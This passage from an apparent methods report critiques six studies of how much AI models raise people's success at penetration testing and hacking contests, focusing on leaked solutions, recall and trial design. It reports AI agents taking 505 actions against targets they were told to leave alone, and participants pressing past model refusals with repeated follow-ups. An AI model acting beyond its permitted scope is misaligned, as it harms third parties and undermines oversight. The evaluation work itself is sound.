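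Both sides describe a real danger, but they are partly arguing about different things. The evaluators' argument justifies hiding the range and its solution while the range is in use. It doesn't justify hiding the analysis code, the success rate in each arm or the number of dropouts, because none of these would help a model or a participant solve the range. Publishing the range would also not prevent every abuse that worries supporters of openness. Trask and colleagues mention an AI lab that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena and then published the best score. The leaderboard was public, but the lab could still choose which result to show. Preregistration addresses this kind of selective reporting more directly than publishing the range does.

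When the owner has a stake in the result, though, published data and a preregistered plan are not enough, because neither shows whether the range is broken. Independent reviewers also need to see the range before the trial. If a company refuses, readers have good reason to give little weight to a low uplift figure.

Happe and Cito warn about training data contamination but released all their own logs. Those logs added little contamination because GOAD already had many public walkthroughs. The first release from a private range could add much more.

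Some people also worry that releasing a range could help criminals practise or help developers train models to attack. The first concern is weak for most ranges, since criminals can already practise the same techniques on GOAD and hundreds of retired machines. It is stronger if the range copies a real organisation's network or contains an attack on an unpatched flaw. USENIX accepts unpatched flaws as a reason for withholding material. The team can remove that part, or wait until a fix is widely installed.

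The more serious concern is that people could train attacking models on the released material, especially the session logs. The same logs could help defenders, and one of Happe and Cito's aims was to show AI companies what their models can do so that they add safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to publish the retired range and the results, but give the full logs only to researchers who agree not to train attacking models on them. That agreement would be hard to enforce, so a team that considers its logs dangerous should let reviewers read them on the team's own computers instead of handing out copies.

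## Judging published trials

A reader of a published trial usually can't test for contamination, because the tests need the target, the model or the logs. But the answers to six questions are enough to work out how published solutions could have affected the result:

- **Where did the target come from?** A network built for the trial starts with no walkthroughs. A retired Hack The Box machine almost certainly has several.
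- **What solutions were public, and when?** The dates to compare are those of the earliest write-up, the model's training cutoff and the trial.
- **What could each arm search?** This includes any search tool built into the model.
- **Who had practised on the target?** The organisers should have asked before assigning people to an arm.
- **Did anyone check the transcripts?** Someone should have looked for passwords used before their discovery and for searches that led to a solution.
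- **Was the environment clean?** Each participant or model should have started on a fresh copy.

The answers also show the direction of the error. Under the bias formula, the measured uplift is too high if published solutions help the AI arm more than the control arm, and too low if the reverse is true.

Few reports answer all six questions. A missing answer makes the result compatible with more values of the true uplift, but it doesn't mean that the trial was contaminated. Reports could often supply the answer in a sentence or two. For example, MITRE (2025), in a study of human hackers that did not test AI, states that participants had no internet access and so could not install their own tools, and that their machines already had the tools each challenge required.

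### The two RAND studies

AISI commissioned the trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest of the three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

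RAND's summary does not say who made the challenges, whether solutions to them were public, or what the control arm could search. AISI often orders custom challenges, so these may have been new, but anyone relying on the 18-point figure should check the full report for these details.

Sperisen and colleagues report that participants had eight hours to work on the harder attack chains, yet nearly everyone failed them, with or without AI. Some people would probably have finished if a walkthrough had been easy to find, and more of the AI arm should have finished if the models had memorized one. Published solutions therefore probably had little effect on how many people completed these chains.

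The evidence from the easiest chain is less clear, because enough people completed it that a remembered solution could have made a difference. But novices gained most on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. The pattern looks more like general teaching than recall, because a model that remembered a walkthrough should also have helped with later steps, where participants need particular passwords and have to choose among several routes.

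The difference between 18 and 5 points is also weak evidence that novices gain more. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 novices. At success rates near 30 per cent, the margin of error would be about 20 points for each figure and about 29 points for the difference between them.

Prior practice could have produced part of this gap, since technical participants are more likely to have trained on public labs, but it probably can't explain all of it. If the true uplift from AI for technical participants were also 18 points, about 72 per cent of them would need to have solved the challenge before for the measured uplift to fall to 5.

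The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals are unrelated to published solutions, but they would lower the measured uplift, as would a walkthrough used by the control arm.

In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved all of the same challenges quickly and cheaply. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

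The newer models are unlikely to have learned the solutions from participants' chats in the trial. The trial ended in January 2026 and the retest describes capabilities as of April, while companies usually collect most of their training data well before they release a model. The chats could in principle have entered the later training data, because Anthropic made both the two models used in the AI arm and the models in the retest. Whether Anthropic was allowed to use the chats depends on the type of account, which RAND's summary does not give.

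The chats also could have contained very few full solutions to the harder chains, because almost nobody completed them. Partial solutions might have helped, but they probably don't explain how agents finished in under an hour what people with AI could not finish in eight hours. But if the challenges had public solutions from the start, the newer models could have learned those or looked them up during the retest. The summary doesn't say whether the agents could search the web.

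The retest did have a different kind of contamination, because one model built on another's progress. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a warning about real attacks, since an agent could exploit what an earlier intruder left behind in a badly repaired system. The problem for measurement is that the second model did not start from a clean target.

Suppose the first model takes 50 minutes to break into a server and create an administrator account, and the second logs in to that account and finishes in 10. The second model appears to be five times as fast, though it may be no better at hacking. In a trial with people, the measured uplift falls if control participants inherit machines that the AI arm has already broken into, and rises if the AI arm inherits compromised machines.

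RAND's summary does not give the number of runs this affected. The main finding probably still holds, since the earlier progress also came from an AI model, but the time and cost figures for the model that ran second are unreliable.

The retest also replaced the 2025 chatbots with agents that run commands themselves, so its improvement over the trial's results reflects both newer models and a new way of using them.

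### The trial with 40 penetration testers

Yu and colleagues describe their target in some detail but do not say where it came from. The network had an outer zone reachable from outside, and office, operations and core zones behind a firewall. Participants received only an entry address and the limits on what they were allowed to attack. The average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without it, and in 18 of the 20 pairs the person with AI scored higher.

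The scenario had a name, which may mean that someone had built it for an earlier purpose, such as a training course, in which case a solution could exist. The researchers therefore tested the model for leaked knowledge, which none of the other five studies clearly reports doing. They gave it the scenario's entry address and exact name, and asked six questions about details they had withheld. The model got none right.

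Other trials should copy this check, which takes very little work. But the researchers do not mention showing the model a scan of the network, and a scan might have prompted its memory.

They also ran the model alone on the same network, with the same limits. It produced 22 valid findings and scored 76, more than the average participant in either arm. But all of its findings were in the outer zone, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. If the model had remembered how to get into the internal network, it would probably have done so.

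One run is weak evidence, however. Even if recall explained the whole 50-point difference between the arms in reaching the internal network, it would have worked in only about half of the sessions, so a single run would fail to show it about half the time. A dozen runs would have been much more informative.

Twelve of the 13 AI-arm participants who got inside entered through the same web application, GoFinance. Two of the three successful control participants broke in through a network gateway instead, a route that worked for nobody with AI. The AI users may have taken the same route because the model had memorised a solution, or because they were all using the same model, which would tend to make the same choices each time.

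The transcripts suggest that the model was not following a memorised path. In one session it was making little further progress attacking another application, SeaCMS, when the participant told it to go back to GoFinance. The lone agent kept working on SeaCMS and never got inside. In another session the model concluded that it had run out of options and found a way into the internal network only after the participant asked it to explore more widely.

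The shared route would matter even if nobody had published a solution, because most of the uplift in reaching the internal network came through one application. The same model might have helped much less on a network without that application, and recruiting more people to attack this network would not show whether that is true.

Yu and colleagues kept screen recordings and 277 session traces with more than 106,000 log records. They used these to study how people direct a model, and classified 1,131 occasions on which a participant intervened. They do not report searching the logs for passwords that the model used before finding them. The research team could still run such a search, but nobody else has access to the raw data.

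The paper does not say whether participants could search the web or had seen the scenario before. It says access to a language model was the only systematic difference between the arms, so any web access was presumably the same for both. Seventeen control participants found nothing on the internal network in eight hours. If they were allowed to search, there was probably no obvious walkthrough to find. Web access therefore probably did not reduce the uplift by much.

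The model may still have known something about the network, which would make the measured uplift too high. But to explain the whole 50-point difference, that knowledge would have to account for the success of 10 of the 13 people who got inside with AI. The failed questions, the lone agent and the transcripts all make that unlikely, so most of the measured uplift on this network is probably real.

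Separate copies of the network prevented one participant's traces from helping another. This separation mattered more in the AI arm, where the researchers counted 505 actions against forbidden targets, compared with 8 in the control arm. An agent that scans networks it was told to leave alone could come across another participant's copy or the organisers' files. The researchers say all testing took place in isolated environments, so this probably did not happen here, but other organisers should check what an agent could reach if it ignored the rules.

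### Contests and reused contest tasks

Contests attract far more people than trials, but contestants with AI may differ in other ways from those without it. In November 2025 Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the AI-assisted teams, 87 (72.5 per cent) solved at least one, compared with 441 (46 per cent) of the human-only teams.

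Nobody assigned the teams at random, though the company calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind. An AI team had to connect an agent to the contest's systems before it could begin, which would discourage casual entrants. Some AI teams were also specialists with their own agents. If 60 per cent of the AI teams would have solved something without AI, the true uplift would be 12.5 percentage points instead of 26.5.

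Secret use of AI by the human-only teams would make the measured advantage too low. The briefing does not explain how Hack The Box kept AI out of those teams. If a tenth of them used it and did as well as the AI teams, the rate for the honest teams would be about 43 per cent, and the gap would grow to about 29 points. Self-selection seems the larger problem, so the measured advantage is more likely to be too high than too low.

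The briefing's headline figure, a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI, needs careful interpretation because Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50 per cent of the time and human teams 40 per cent, and the rates on a much harder challenge are 5 and 1 per cent. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1, although the AI teams solve only about a third more challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the company reports average solve rates of 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of 1.7.

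The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human teams, so comparing the best teams provides only weak evidence about AI.

The briefing does not say whether the challenges were new, what the teams could search or whether anyone checked the AI teams' logs. If the challenges were new, recall of published solutions cannot have mattered much. If Hack The Box reused old ones, the human teams could have looked up the solutions, and the AI teams could have looked them up or recalled them from training, so the comparison could be biased in favor of either side.

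*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* is much clearer about its targets. The university contest had 17 challenges, all of them new, which a security firm helped write.

All 41 participants had an AI assistant. The contest's other 54 entrants cannot serve as a control arm, because they had just not joined the study and the researchers did not stop them from using AI. The paper reports that 64 per cent of participants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of experience with AI achieved intermediate to high scores. This does not establish that AI can make up for missing knowledge, because people who have used AI on many security problems have also practised solving them, and that practice may have raised their scores.

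The researchers also gave the challenges to 12 combinations of model and agent program. The best scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. These results are good evidence of what agents can do without a walkthrough, with two reservations. The top-scoring agent came from one of NeuroGrid's leading AI teams, and the researchers relied on its developers to run it and describe how they had prompted it. For Claude Code, the researchers tried six versions of the instructions and reported the best result, which makes it look somewhat better than a single attempt would.

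The developers then retried the five challenges their agent had failed, this time giving it hints, and solved two more. The extra 800 points would have put them in first place. This gain may overstate the value of a human partner, because the developers had already seen the agent fail and knew where it needed help. Running the agent alone again on the same five challenges would have shown how much of the gain came from a second try.

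The researchers plan to release the challenges as a benchmark, after which they will be public targets like any other.

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, reused old challenges. Schachner, then an undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt, had about six years of experience in computer systems work but none in hacking contests. She used the agent program CAI, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to attempt five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, and solved four. The researchers compared her results with the answers of 29 people who had tried challenges from the same contest.

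The contest had ended before the study used its tasks, so the student or the models may have had access to write-ups that the original contestants did not have. If so, the write-ups could raise m but not w in the formula, and any resulting error would make the AI look more helpful than it was. The paper does not discuss write-ups or say whether the student could search for them.

Her results do not look like those of someone who had all the solutions. She made 20 attempts at a cryptography challenge over ten hours without solving it. Another challenge took her seven hours, while the contestants averaged under two. A walkthrough may have helped with one of the other three, but there is no sign that it did.

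The comparison has larger problems than contamination. Three of the four challenges she solved were also solved by nearly everyone who tried them, so they leave little room to measure any advantage from AI. Only four survey respondents had tried the fourth, and two of them solved it. The contestants reported their own times, perhaps from memory, and 69 per cent of them had some experience using AI in penetration testing. If they also used it in the contest, the comparison understates what AI adds. Schachner and Wachter sensibly avoid statistical tests and present the work as a case study. It shows that one technically skilled beginner could solve these tasks with AI, but not whether she could have solved them without it.

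### The six studies compared

In the table, "not in summary" means RAND's summary does not cover the point, and "not reported" means the study's own paper or briefing does not. The last column lists all likely sources of error, including those unrelated to published solutions.

| Study | Origin of target | Public solutions | Web access | Prior practice on target | Check for recalled or copied solutions | Clean environment | Likely error |
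|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Either direction on the easiest chain; probably small on the harder ones |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Same challenges as the trial | Not in summary | Not in summary | No participants | Noticed one model using another's progress | No, in at least one case | Agents may look too fast and cheap; no uplift measured |
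| Yu and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Six questions to the model; no search of logs reported | Separate, identical copies | Too high if the model knew the network, but probably not by much |
| Hack The Box, NeuroGrid | Not reported whether new | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Probably too high, because teams were not randomised |
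| *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* | 17 new challenges | None before the contest | Not reported | None possible before the contest | Logs studied for other purposes | Not reported | No uplift measured |
| Schachner and Wachter | Previous year's contest | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Rebuilt for the study | Too high if write-ups helped; too low if contestants used AI |
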